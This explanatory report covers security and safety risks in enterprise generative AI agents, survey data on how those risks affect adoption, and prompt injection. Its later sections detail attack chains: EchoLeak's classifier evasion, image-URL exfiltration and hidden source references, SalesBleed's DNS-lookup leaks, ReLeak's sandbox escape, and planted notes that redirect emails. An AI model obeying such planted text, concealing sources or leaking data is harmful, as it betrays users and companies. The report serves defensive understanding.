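# Security and safety risks that hold back enterprise generative AI applications, and automated ways to find and reduce them

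## What a generative AI application is made of, and where its risks enter

A generative AI application combines a large language model (LLM) with instructions, company data, software tools and a user interface. The LLM is a neural network trained to continue text, and it can follow instructions in ordinary language. Companies use these applications to answer customers, search internal documents and write code. An agent is an application in which the LLM chooses and carries out several steps, such as searching records and then sending an email.

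This flexibility brings problems that conventional software rarely has. A refund form on a website accepts only an order number, whereas an LLM accepts any text, so a sentence buried in an email can change what the application does next. The application can also go wrong without an attack, for instance by promising a customer terms that the company never offered.

### A refund request, step by step

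An online retailer might have a support agent that reads customer emails and order records, consults a policy manual and can issue refunds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, built a research version of such an agent in *τ-bench* (2024). Their mock shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can use fifteen software functions, seven of which change the database, and another LLM plays the customers. The shop's written policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to identify each customer by email address or by name and postal code. The agent must also serve only one customer per conversation, get an explicit yes before it changes an order, and hand over to a human whatever it cannot handle.

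A customer opens the retailer's support chat. Her kettle arrived cracked, she has already emailed about it, and she wants a refund. The application assembles its first request to the LLM. The request begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and a description of each tool the agent may use. The customer's message follows.

The LLM responds with a tool call, which is text that names a function and gives the values to run it with. Here the function looks up an order. The LLM can only output text, so it cannot query the database itself. The surrounding program reads the call, runs the function, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the LLM. The same loop then fetches emails that mention the order and the policy manual's passage on damaged goods. Fetching relevant documents and adding them to the model's input is called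 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The agent asks the customer to confirm. After she does, the LLM writes a different kind of call, one that moves money, and then writes the reply that she sees.

| Text in the transcript | Who controls the words |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The retailer's developers |
| Chat messages | The customer, or someone posing as her |
| Order lookup | The LLM |
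| Order record | The retailer for prices and dates, the customer for the address and gift note, the courier for delivery notes |
| Emails about the order | Anyone who knows the support address |
| Passage from the policy manual | The retailer's staff, so long as nobody else can edit the manual |
| Refund call and reply | The LLM, under the influence of everything above |

Much of this is untrusted content, meaning text that neither the developer nor the user wrote or checked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on agents, treats the system prompt and the user's task as trusted and whatever the tools return as untrusted. For a public support chat, this probably places too much trust in the user, since the customer may be the attacker.

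It also matters whether the retailer's rules are enforced in code or only stated in the policy. In the mock shop, Yao and colleagues wrote a check into the refund function, so a refund to a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error whatever the LLM requests. Other rules appear only in the policy. If "refund only to the original card" is one of them, it is enforced only if the LLM follows it.

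### One sequence of tokens

By the time the refund goes out, the LLM's input contains text from the retailer, the customer, the courier and anyone who sent an email. The LLM receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments represented as numbers. Its basic operation is to predict the next token from all the tokens before it.

Developers label each message with a role. In the format OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, a reserved marker opens each message, a role name follows, and another marker introduces the content. The roles, from most to least authority, are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. The text usually called the system prompt goes under the developer role. Other model families use different markers for the same roles, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.

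But the markers are also tokens, in the same sequence as the customer's email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a chain of command, which OpenAI instructs the model to apply when instructions conflict. The model learns in training to give some labels priority over others, but nothing in the format forces it to do so.

Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping commands separate from data, so that the database engine can never run data as a command. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of such separate channels. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not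 SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and have no built-in distinction between commands and data. David C recommends that companies instead think of the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. The worst case to plan for is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

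In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because only the label varied, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The style of the text outweighed its label, since the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent with the whole conversation labeled as user text.

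Confusion about roles seems to help attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested ignored a plain fake command in a web page at least 98 percent of the time. But the researchers suspect that this resistance comes mostly from memorised attack patterns, which would give little protection against new kinds of attack.

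Some researchers are trying to build a firmer boundary between instructions and data. *LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language because standard training runs over a flat token sequence, so a model may learn to carry out instruction-like text wherever it appears. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models on reserved markers and an execution block that specifies which instruction to run and which data to run it on. Ordinary text cannot spell these markers, so an email could not forge them. The model still has to learn to respect them, so the boundary depends on training, though it may be stronger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes the delimiters, role labels and written warnings in common use as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

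### Security failures and safety failures

A security failure occurs when someone makes the application act against its owner or users. A safety failure occurs when the application causes harm, with or without an attacker.

Definitions of "safety" and "security" vary considerably. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides the two by intent, so that safety covers only unintended harm. Microsoft's red team uses "safety" for illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech, and "security" for harms such as data theft (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). Cisco, which sells security products, counts fairness and alignment with human values as part of safety, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) acknowledges that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both terms inconsistently.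 Counts of "AI safety incidents" can therefore cover quite different events, depending on the definition used.

Lin and colleagues illustrate why the difference matters with a checksum, a short number that a sender computes from a message to reveal accidental damage on a noisy line. It doesn't protect against an adversary, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. Similarly, testing the retailer's agent on a thousand ordinary customer conversations would reveal many of its accidental mistakes but probably none of its weaknesses to a planted email, because ordinary customers don't plant emails.

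One event can be both a security failure and a safety failure. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled the kettle because its base can overheat. An outside seller on the retailer's site wants to avoid paying for returns, so it sends the support inbox an email with hidden text that leads the agent to tell customers the recall does not affect them. A customer asks about the recall, the agent reassures her, and the kettle starts a fire. This is a security failure because an outsider controlled the agent's answers, and a safety failure because a customer was harmed. The agent could also give her the same reassurance because it retrieved a page of the manual that predates the recall, and the same fire would then be a safety failure with no attack to detect.

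### Basic terms of attack and defence

The seller's email is a prompt injection, text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because it sits in untrusted content. A customer attempts a direct injection by typing a chat message that imitates new rules from head office, hoping for a refund on a five-year-old order. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the application's own user, who has done nothing unusual.

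A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who coaxes weapon-making instructions out of the retailer's support chat has jailbroken the model, though the retailer loses no money or data. The labels overlap in practice, and NIST describes injections that contain a jailbreak. The difference matters for defence, as He and colleagues explain, because the agent can simply refuse a jailbreak, but when an email contains an indirect injection, it has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the email to complete the customer's legitimate request. An agent that stops work at every odd email resists attack but is useless to customers, so careful studies also report benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the application completes when not under attack.

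Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues include tests in which the tester plays an ordinary user who runs into trouble by accident. In automated red teaming, software searches for these failures. The retailer might have a second LLM, the attacker model, write hundreds of hostile emails and send them to a copy of the agent that handles no real money. Another program or LLM, called the judge, then decides whether each test made the agent fail. Judges miss some failures. The judge in *τ-bench* mainly compares the final database with the only correct outcome. This check is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues note that it can pass an agent that made the right change without asking the customer first.

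A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the application runs, and can block or change them. The retailer could scan incoming emails for hidden instructions, or hold every refund above $200 until an employee approves it.

The usual measure of these risks is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose the retailer's testers pick 50 goals, such as getting a refund on a stranger's order, and try each one 20 times. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 15 goals, the rate is 3 percent by attempt and 30 percent by goal.

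*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Microsoft Research) shows that published comparisons of jailbreak methods count success inconsistently. One study counted its own method as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, but judged a rival method on a single response. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent. In the paper's own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, repeating each request 50 times at a high randomness setting, without any jailbreak, produced at least one harmful response for 83 percent of the requests.

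The judge also adds error. If the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly labels a share t of real successes but wrongly labels a share f of failures as successes, the reported rate will average tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50 percent, with a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both. The reported rates can be 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, only because the judge makes different mistakes on them. A vendor's figure is hard to compare with anyone else's if it comes without the number of tries and the judge's error rates.

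### Building an application and using a chatbot

The retailer's agent is one of several ways a company can use generative AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells access to LLMs, and its *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts customers' uses into five scopes by how much of the system the customer owns. In scope 1, an employee uses a public chatbot, for example to get marketing ideas. In scope 2, the company buys software with AI features. In scope 3, it builds its own application on a supplier's model, and AWS's example is a customer support chatbot much like the retailer's. In scope 4, it trains a supplier's model further on its own data, and in scope 5, it trains a model from scratch.

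The risks depend on how much the customer controls. In the first two scopes, AWS shows the customer controlling only its own data. If a marketer at the retailer pastes a customer list into a public chatbot, the worry is where the list goes, since the provider may use it to improve its models. The retailer cannot change the chatbot's model, so it relies mainly on contracts and rules for staff. With its own agent, the retailer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and sets the refund limit, so it can test and repair the application. Most work on red teaming and guardrails for applications concerns this situation. Surveys often mix the two situations, so a manager who reports that security worries have held back generative AI may be thinking of a ban on ChatGPT in the office or of a support agent that never launched.

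## How far security and safety concerns slow adoption

Surveys suggest that security concerns hold back everyday business use of generative AI less widely than executives and security vendors often say. People whose work includes AI risk name security more often than anything else as the obstacle to wider use of agents, but businesses in general more often say that they lack the skills or have no use for AI. Many companies that worry about security deploy AI anyway, though often with limits on what it may do on its own.

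A company can respond to security concerns in four ways. The retailer might decide not to build its refund agent. It might run a pilot with a small group of customers, then delay the full launch for months while the security team reviews the agent. It might launch an agent that only drafts refunds, which an employee then approves. Or it might let the agent pay refunds without approval and accept the risk of a planted email. A manager could report serious security concerns in any of these cases, so a count of worried managers is a poor measure of how many applications never launched.

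### Who names security as the main obstacle

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of respondents cited security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations.

All the respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They probably know better than most colleagues why a release stalled, but raising risks is also part of many of their jobs, and people in other roles, such as sales, might have named a different obstacle, such as budget. The question was about *fully* scaling agents, so a company could already run several and still give this answer. "Security and risk" is also a broad category that could include a wrong answer about a warranty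 as well as a stolen customer list.

It is also unclear how many respondents named security as their top barrier. McKinsey describes it in the text as the top barrier for nearly two-thirds of them, but in a chart heading as the most frequently cited obstacle, which would also fit a question that allowed several answers. McKinsey sells advice on AI and argues in the report that spending on responsible AI pays off.

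Another McKinsey survey, *Building the AI-powered organization*, produced a different list. It draws on more than 10,000 leaders in 15 countries, whose top barriers include regulatory, ethical and legal risk, concerns about AI itself, and organisational problems such as change management.

TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments* reports that Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, told the company's AI Summit on February 3, 2026 that security was becoming a prerequisite for adoption for the first time, because people will never use systems they do not trust. This argument also helps Cisco's sales. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also told the summit that companies' uptake of AI was surprisingly slow. He said nobody has a great answer yet for how to balance security and data access against the usefulness of the models.

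Another explanation, from AWS chief executive Matt Garman at the same event, is that many companies began AI trials without good criteria for success, which made it hard to choose which trials to put into production. TechTarget nevertheless calls security the biggest impediment at this stage, based on the executives' remarks and a Black Duck report that assessed the security activities of 111 organisations. Neither source measures how many AI projects security concerns have stopped.

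### Companies that use no AI

Government surveys reach ordinary businesses, including many that have never considered building an agent. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned phone interviews with 3,500 private businesses, nearly all with at least five employees, between February and May 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16 percent of businesses used AI. Asked what prevented adoption, or had done so in the past, 71 percent said they had not identified a use for AI and 60 percent cited limited skills. Far fewer cited unclear regulation (28 percent), cost (23 percent) or ethical concerns (22 percent).

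However, the list of possible answers did not include security, so the survey doesn't show how security ranks against skills as a barrier. It does show that most businesses have a more basic reason for not using AI. They see no use for it, so they never get as far as considering whether it is secure. Ethical concerns are a poor proxy for security concerns. Businesses that had ethical concerns rated them as a significant barrier more often than any other, but in follow-up interviews they talked about job losses and biased hiring.

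Those interviews, with 100 of the businesses, provide more direct evidence. Keeping data secure and getting accurate outputs were the most common challenges in deploying AI safely, yet most of the businesses told DSIT that concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed deployment. This finding probably applies better to writing tools than to agents, because only 7 percent of the businesses that used AI had any agents, and a tool that drafts marketing text can do far less damage than one that pays refunds.

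A much larger survey by the US Census Bureau drew about 117,000 responses from a sample of 1.2 million businesses, a response rate of around 10 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used these responses and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Most firms are small, and weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the share to 32 percent. In the Bureau's regular survey, use then stayed between 17 and 20 percent up to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

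JBizNews reports from the Census data that nearly 82 percent of firms with fewer than five employees called AI "not applicable" to their business. Others cited privacy, cost or a lack of knowledge as reasons for not using it. The 82 percent is probably a share of the firms without AI, because about 18 percent of small firms use it, and a share of all small firms would leave almost no room for other answers. Few firms this small would build their own application.

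Privacy ranks higher in euro-area research described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Among firms with little or no AI, a lack of skills is again the top barrier, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

### Why the same privacy concern can be 53 percent or 9 percent

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses with at least ten workers why they do not use AI. Publications put the share citing privacy concerns in 2025 at either about 53 percent or about 9 percent, because they use different denominators.

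The higher figure covers only firms that have considered AI and do not use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports that 52.72 percent of these firms cited concerns about data protection and privacy. The group makes up only 11.1 percent of all the firms that Eurostat covers, so those citing these concerns make up about 5.9 percent of the total.

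The lower figure comes from Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, which reports that 9.31 percent of companies with more than 250 workers cited the same concern. The article does not give the denominator, but it is almost certainly all companies of that size. *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025), from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, reports that privacy concerns affected 57 percent of large German firms that had considered AI in 2024 but were not yet using it. A share of 9 percent for the same kind of group across the EU would be very hard to reconcile with this. Eurostat's list of units, which AllThatStats' *Artificial intelligence by size class of enterprise* copies, includes both "percentage of enterprises" and the percentage of those that ever considered AI.

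| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Firms that considered AI but do not use it | All firms with 10 or more workers | All large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.31% | 7.76% | 10.32% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.61% | about 6% | 8.12% |
| Privacy and data protection | 52.72% | about 6% | 9.31% |
| AI not useful | 17.79% | about 2% | 1.55% |

The figures marked "about" come from the same multiplication. Neither denominator shows how often privacy contributes to a large company's decision not to use AI, but that can be estimated. Since 55.03 percent of large EU firms use AI, about 45 percent do not. The 9.31 percent that gave privacy as a reason are therefore roughly one in five of the large firms without AI. Privacy was not necessarily the deciding reason, because firms could give several.

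Privacy concerns are also only a partial measure of security concerns. A company may worry that even a secure chatbot would break data-protection law, and an attacker may obtain a fraudulent refund without exposing any personal data. Eurostat offers eight reasons and, like DSIT, leaves out security. It also leaves out the financial sector, where tricking an AI agent could cause especially large losses. The share citing privacy rose from 48.83 percent in 2024 to 52.72 percent in 2025, while the share citing expertise hardly moved, but the AI Council at BCCI points out that two observations are too few to establish a trend.

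These official figures give little support to the claim that security is the main reason some companies use no AI at all. It could still be the main reason in particular industries, since nobody asked the question directly.

### Pilots that do not reach production

If security matters more at a later stage, it should show up among the many companies that have tried AI but don't yet use it widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 nations, which ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026. Of the organisations that use AI, 44 percent were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 percent in mid-2025. The share still experimenting fell from 32 to 22 percent, but the share running pilots rose from 30 to 34 percent, so more than half had not got past the pilot stage.

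Agents nevertheless spread quickly in big companies. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while it stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. McKinsey's trust survey, conducted in the middle of that year, found that security was the top barrier to scaling agents fully. The two findings are compatible because an agent in one department is enough to count as scaling. Security concerns did not stop large companies from expanding their use of agents, but they may have slowed the expansion, and neither survey can show whether they did.

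One in five respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs, including charges for each token a model reads or writes, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. This 20 percent is not directly comparable with the two-thirds who named security as a barrier in the trust survey, so the ratio between the two figures does not measure the relative importance of security and cost. The cost question asked whether something had actually limited use, whereas the security question asked for a barrier, which a manager can name without having cancelled or delayed anything because of it. The larger survey also included all kinds of jobs, while the trust survey drew on people who deal with AI risk and investment.

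A pilot might also stall because it doesn't make enough money, and a company that can't show a return has little reason to pay for a security review. Only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, even though 80 percent said it had made them personally more productive. These results fit Garman's explanation at least as well as Patel's.

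Other surveys also find that many firms use AI but most use it in limited ways. PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* reports European Central Bank research in which 70 percent of surveyed firms use AI and only 7 percent use it intensively. In the US, Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms with AI limit it to three or fewer business functions. These results don't show why use is limited. The central bank's 70 percent is more than three times Eurostat's 20 percent for EU firms in 2025, so the choice of sample and the definition of "use" can affect the figure more than a year or two of real growth.

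The evidence on delay is therefore mostly indirect, because none of these surveys followed individual projects from pilot to production and recorded what each was waiting for. The closest measure of waiting time is from DSIT's survey, in which 71 percent of businesses with AI tools had considered them for about a year before deployment. That figure measures time spent deciding whether to adopt a tool, such as a writing assistant, rather than time a finished agent spent waiting for a security team's approval. Regulation and insurance can also delay a launch. Security probably delays some agents considerably, as the people closest to the decision report, but it is unknown how many agents are delayed or for how long.

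### Narrower deployments and accepted risks

There is better evidence that these concerns limit how companies use generative AI, because companies can report the limits they have set. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2026 survey of senior leaders at large corporations by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Forty-three percent had already marked out high-risk uses in which they would not let agents act autonomously, and nearly 60 percent planned to have employees validate each of their agents' outputs. The second figure measures only plans, which a busy company may not carry out.

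Black Duck's assessment found a similar pattern in software development. TechTarget reports that the company, which sells software security tools, recorded a 12 percent rise in the number of teams that rank risks to decide where LLM-written code may run. That figure does not show what share of all teams have such a rule. In DSIT's survey, two-thirds of businesses with AI reported significant human input or checking, though much of that checking probably exists to catch ordinary mistakes rather than to guard against attacks.

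These limits reduce the money an agent saves. If an employee has to approve every refund, for example, the retailer still pays for the employee's time. This may be part of why 58 percent of KPMG's respondents said that cybersecurity risks made it difficult to demonstrate a return on their AI investments. If so, security concerns slow adoption partly by making AI investments harder to justify financially, and a survey that treats security and cost as separate barriers would not show this connection.

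In the same survey, three-quarters of the leaders were worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools, and 91 percent said that data security, privacy and risk concerns were the top factor shaping their AI strategy for the next six months. Yet more than half of the organisations were deploying agents, and another 30 percent were testing them. Since 75 percent of respondents were worried and more than 50 percent worked for companies deploying agents, at least a quarter must have been in both groups. The true share is probably higher.

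Some of these companies may have good controls. KPMG found that 20 percent of organisations still experimenting with AI felt confident about managing its risks, compared with 49 percent of the most advanced. KPMG takes this as a sign that governance improves as AI becomes part of daily operations. But confidence could also lead companies to deploy more AI, or companies could get used to a risk that has not yet hurt them.

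TrendAI, a security vendor, reports that 67 percent of decision-makers felt pressed to approve AI despite security concerns, which is almost the opposite of the usual claim that such concerns slow adoption. The figure measures pressure, not approvals, and a vendor benefits from the impression that its customers are under-protected. But it is consistent with KPMG's picture of companies that deploy AI despite their worries, and with McKinsey's finding that, for almost every type of risk, more organisations consider it relevant than are working to reduce it.

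Some evidence suggests that security work and wider use of AI can grow together. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and significant value, with the other respondents. The high performers were more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions, and much more likely to be working to reduce the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. They also spend more on AI, which could explain both differences, and companies with more agents have more to protect. Still, this pattern would be surprising if attention to risk mainly led companies to hold back.

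### Why reported incident rates differ so much

Whether it is reasonable to accept the risk depends partly on how often incidents occur, and survey estimates vary widely. In McKinsey's trust survey, about 8 percent of organisations reported AI-related incidents, roughly the same as the year before. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), the corresponding figures range from 62 to 72 percent. AvePoint, which sells software for controlling access to company data, commissioned the survey from Osterman Research.

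The two surveys counted different things. AvePoint's figures cover unauthorised access to data in connection with AI, which might include an employee asking an office chatbot about pay and receiving a salary file that the company forgot to lock. McKinsey asked about AI-related incidents generally, and many managers would probably use that word only for something serious enough to need a formal response. AvePoint's range also applies only to the respondents who were confident that they could prevent unauthorised access, more than four in five of the total. It suggests that some of them were overconfident, but it isn't a rate for all companies.

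The period a survey question covers also affects the reported incident rate. If a company has a 5 percent chance of an incident each month, independent of other months, its chance of at least one is about 14 percent over three months and 46 percent over a year. Two surveys of the same companies could therefore produce very different rates just because one covered the last quarter and the other the last year. Large companies also tend to answer "yes" more often, since one incident in any department is enough.

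Reported incidents also depend on what companies can detect. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 17.6 percent of organisations could not determine whether their employees were using unsanctioned AI tools, up from 6.3 percent in 2025. For unsanctioned agents, the share was 21.1 percent. Such a company can honestly report no incidents even if some occurred, and a company that installs better monitoring may report more incidents without having become less safe. McKinsey's figure held steady at 8 percent while large companies were rapidly adding agents, which could mean either that each agent has become less likely to cause problems or that companies now notice a smaller share of them.

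## How attackers take over or extract data from an application

Most known attacks on generative AI applications start with text that the application reads during normal use. The attacker needs no password or malicious program, because the application already has access to the company's data and tools. The text can arrive in a chat message, an email, an agent's stored memory or a tool from an outside supplier. Security researchers have attacked real products through all four routes, but there are far fewer known cases of outsiders doing real damage this way. The clearest of those cases involve tampered tools and add-ons rather than planted emails.

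### Direct injection

In a direct injection, the attacker controls whatever the application lets a user type. An attacker might try to get an undeserved refund from the retailer's agent, or to extract its system prompt and tool list, which would help in planning a better attack. Requiring a login doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can be a customer with a valid account.

Companies often put a filter on the chat window to reject off-topic or suspicious messages, but other parts of the application may also feed text to the LLM. Rein Security, which sells security for agents, tested the shopping assistant of an unnamed major retailer. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the main chat had a stricter filter than the ordinary search field, so the researchers mainly attacked through search. They also found that the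 product comparison feature would fetch web content they controlled. Rein says the combination exposed the assistant's internal instructions and tools, and finally let the researchers run their own code in its backend.

Rein reported the flaws on March 13, 2026 and said they were still unfixed on July 16. Outsiders can't check this account while the retailer is anonymous, and Rein has a product to sell that benefits from its conclusion that filtering the LLM's inputs and outputs is not enough. But the weakly protected search field is a plausible mistake, because a team that thinks of the chat window as the AI part of the app can easily forget that search reaches the same model.

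### Indirect injection

In an indirect injection, the attacker controls only some content that the agent will read later. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes a bill-paying agent that normally retrieves the bill, extracts the details, verifies the account, starts the transfer and confirms the payment. Instructions hidden in the bill can add steps to this sequence and send money to the attacker's account.

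Zhu and Yang write the agent's run as τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T), where each o is something the agent observes and each a is an action, such as a tool call. The user's task is u, the attacker's goal is z, and the planted text is x. The attacker chooses x once and cannot change u or step in after the run starts. The agent reads x as part of one observation, and the attack succeeds if the later actions achieve z.

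Ordinary checks detect little of this. An email filter looks for malware and dangerous links, and x may contain neither. Access controls check whether the agent has permission to make transfers, which it does.

Planted text can also work without looking like a command. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) contains 215 test scenarios built for StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to update a customer's account note and email a summary to the account owner. The attacker has added a line to the note that looks like a routine notice that such summaries now go to a different address, and the agent sends the summary to that address. Across eight models, the attacks' success rate ranged from 32 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

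These rates are higher than a company should expect in practice. The researchers filtered the scenarios using a weaker model, allowed up to five attempts at each and counted partial successes, so they treat the absolute figures as an upper bound. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Two other kinds of attack worked at most 2 percent of the time, because the user's request set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description. Vague requests seem to let an attacker fill in the details.

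### How EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, which is why researchers call the attack "zero-click". *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs got past four of Microsoft's controls.

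The first was a classifier that detects prompt injections. Aim Labs phrased the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the email resembled ordinary business mail. The email then had to reach the LLM. Copilot retrieves documents relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote one long email with sections on several common workplace topics, which made it a plausible match for many questions.

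When an employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot read the email together with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it picked out the most sensitive information and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. A filter meant to remove external links missed this one because it was written in a less common format. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the full address, including the data, to the server. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved Teams service would fetch any address passed to it, so it forwarded the data to the attacker. Copilot also followed an instruction not to refer to the email, which kept it out of the source references that might have alerted the employee.

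Ravia calls the central flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company made the LLM use the company's internal data without the user's consent. The classifier looked for suspicious wording and the other three controls dealt with links, domains and references, so none of the four checked for this violation.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That is somewhat overstated, since the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) also notes that people had already found similar attacks in a dozen products. EchoLeak seems to have been new in that it needed no click and worked on such a widely used product.

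### Why data theft needs three conditions

Willison calls the general pattern a "lethal trifecta", in which an application has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out.

Each condition is necessary for this kind of theft. Without private data, a deceived application has nothing worth stealing. If the application reads only text that the company trusts, an outsider cannot instruct it. If it cannot send anything out, the data stays inside the company even if the LLM follows the attacker's instructions. The three conditions make theft possible but not certain, because the LLM may ignore the planted text. Other attacks don't always need all three. For example, an email that tricks the retailer's agent into paying a refund doesn't need to extract any data.

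The retailer's agent meets all three conditions. It can look up customers' addresses and orders, it reads emails from anyone who knows the support address, and it writes replies. An attacker could send an email about a parcel with a hidden request for other customers' details, and the agent might include them in its reply. Copilot mainly answers employees, so Microsoft can at least try to stop data from leaving the company by any route. The retailer's agent has to reply to outsiders, so the retailer would instead have to limit which records the agent can read in each conversation.

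Attackers can extract data through actions that don't look like sending data. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Miggo found. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the private ones into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. A filter on outgoing email would have missed this. Google has since fixed the flaw.

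Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the application's ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Two attacks from 2026 suggest that this is still hard, because a large product has many ways to send data out and its developers may not know all of them.

### SalesBleed and ReLeak

SalesBleed is the closer of the two to the retailer's situation. Salesforce lets companies put a form on their public website that saves visitors' entries to the company's customer relationship management (CRM) database. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that an attacker could hide instructions in an entry. When one of Salesforce's Agentforce agents later processed the record, it retrieved company names and deal sizes and leaked them through domain-name lookups. A computer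 makes such a lookup to find a server, and whoever runs the domain receives the requested name, so the name can contain stolen data. This technique evaded Salesforce's filter for outgoing links.

An earlier attack, ForcedLeak, used the same type of form. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that ForcedLeak sent the data out through an image address on a domain that Salesforce still trusted.

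The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, also developed ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three began with an email that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In the first, Bing fetched an image whose address contained the stolen data. In the second, Copilot created Word, PDF or other files containing web addresses, which Microsoft's background systems then opened. The third escaped the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, which should not have been able to reach outside servers. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

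| Attack | Discoverer | Vendor's fix | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs, January 2025 | May 2025, with no action needed from customers | None, according to Microsoft |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce | Zenity Labs, which told Salesforce in June 2026 | August 18, 2026 | Poireault mentions none |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs, which published on December 3, 2026 | Three patches between September 17 and November 15, 2026 | Cato knows of none |

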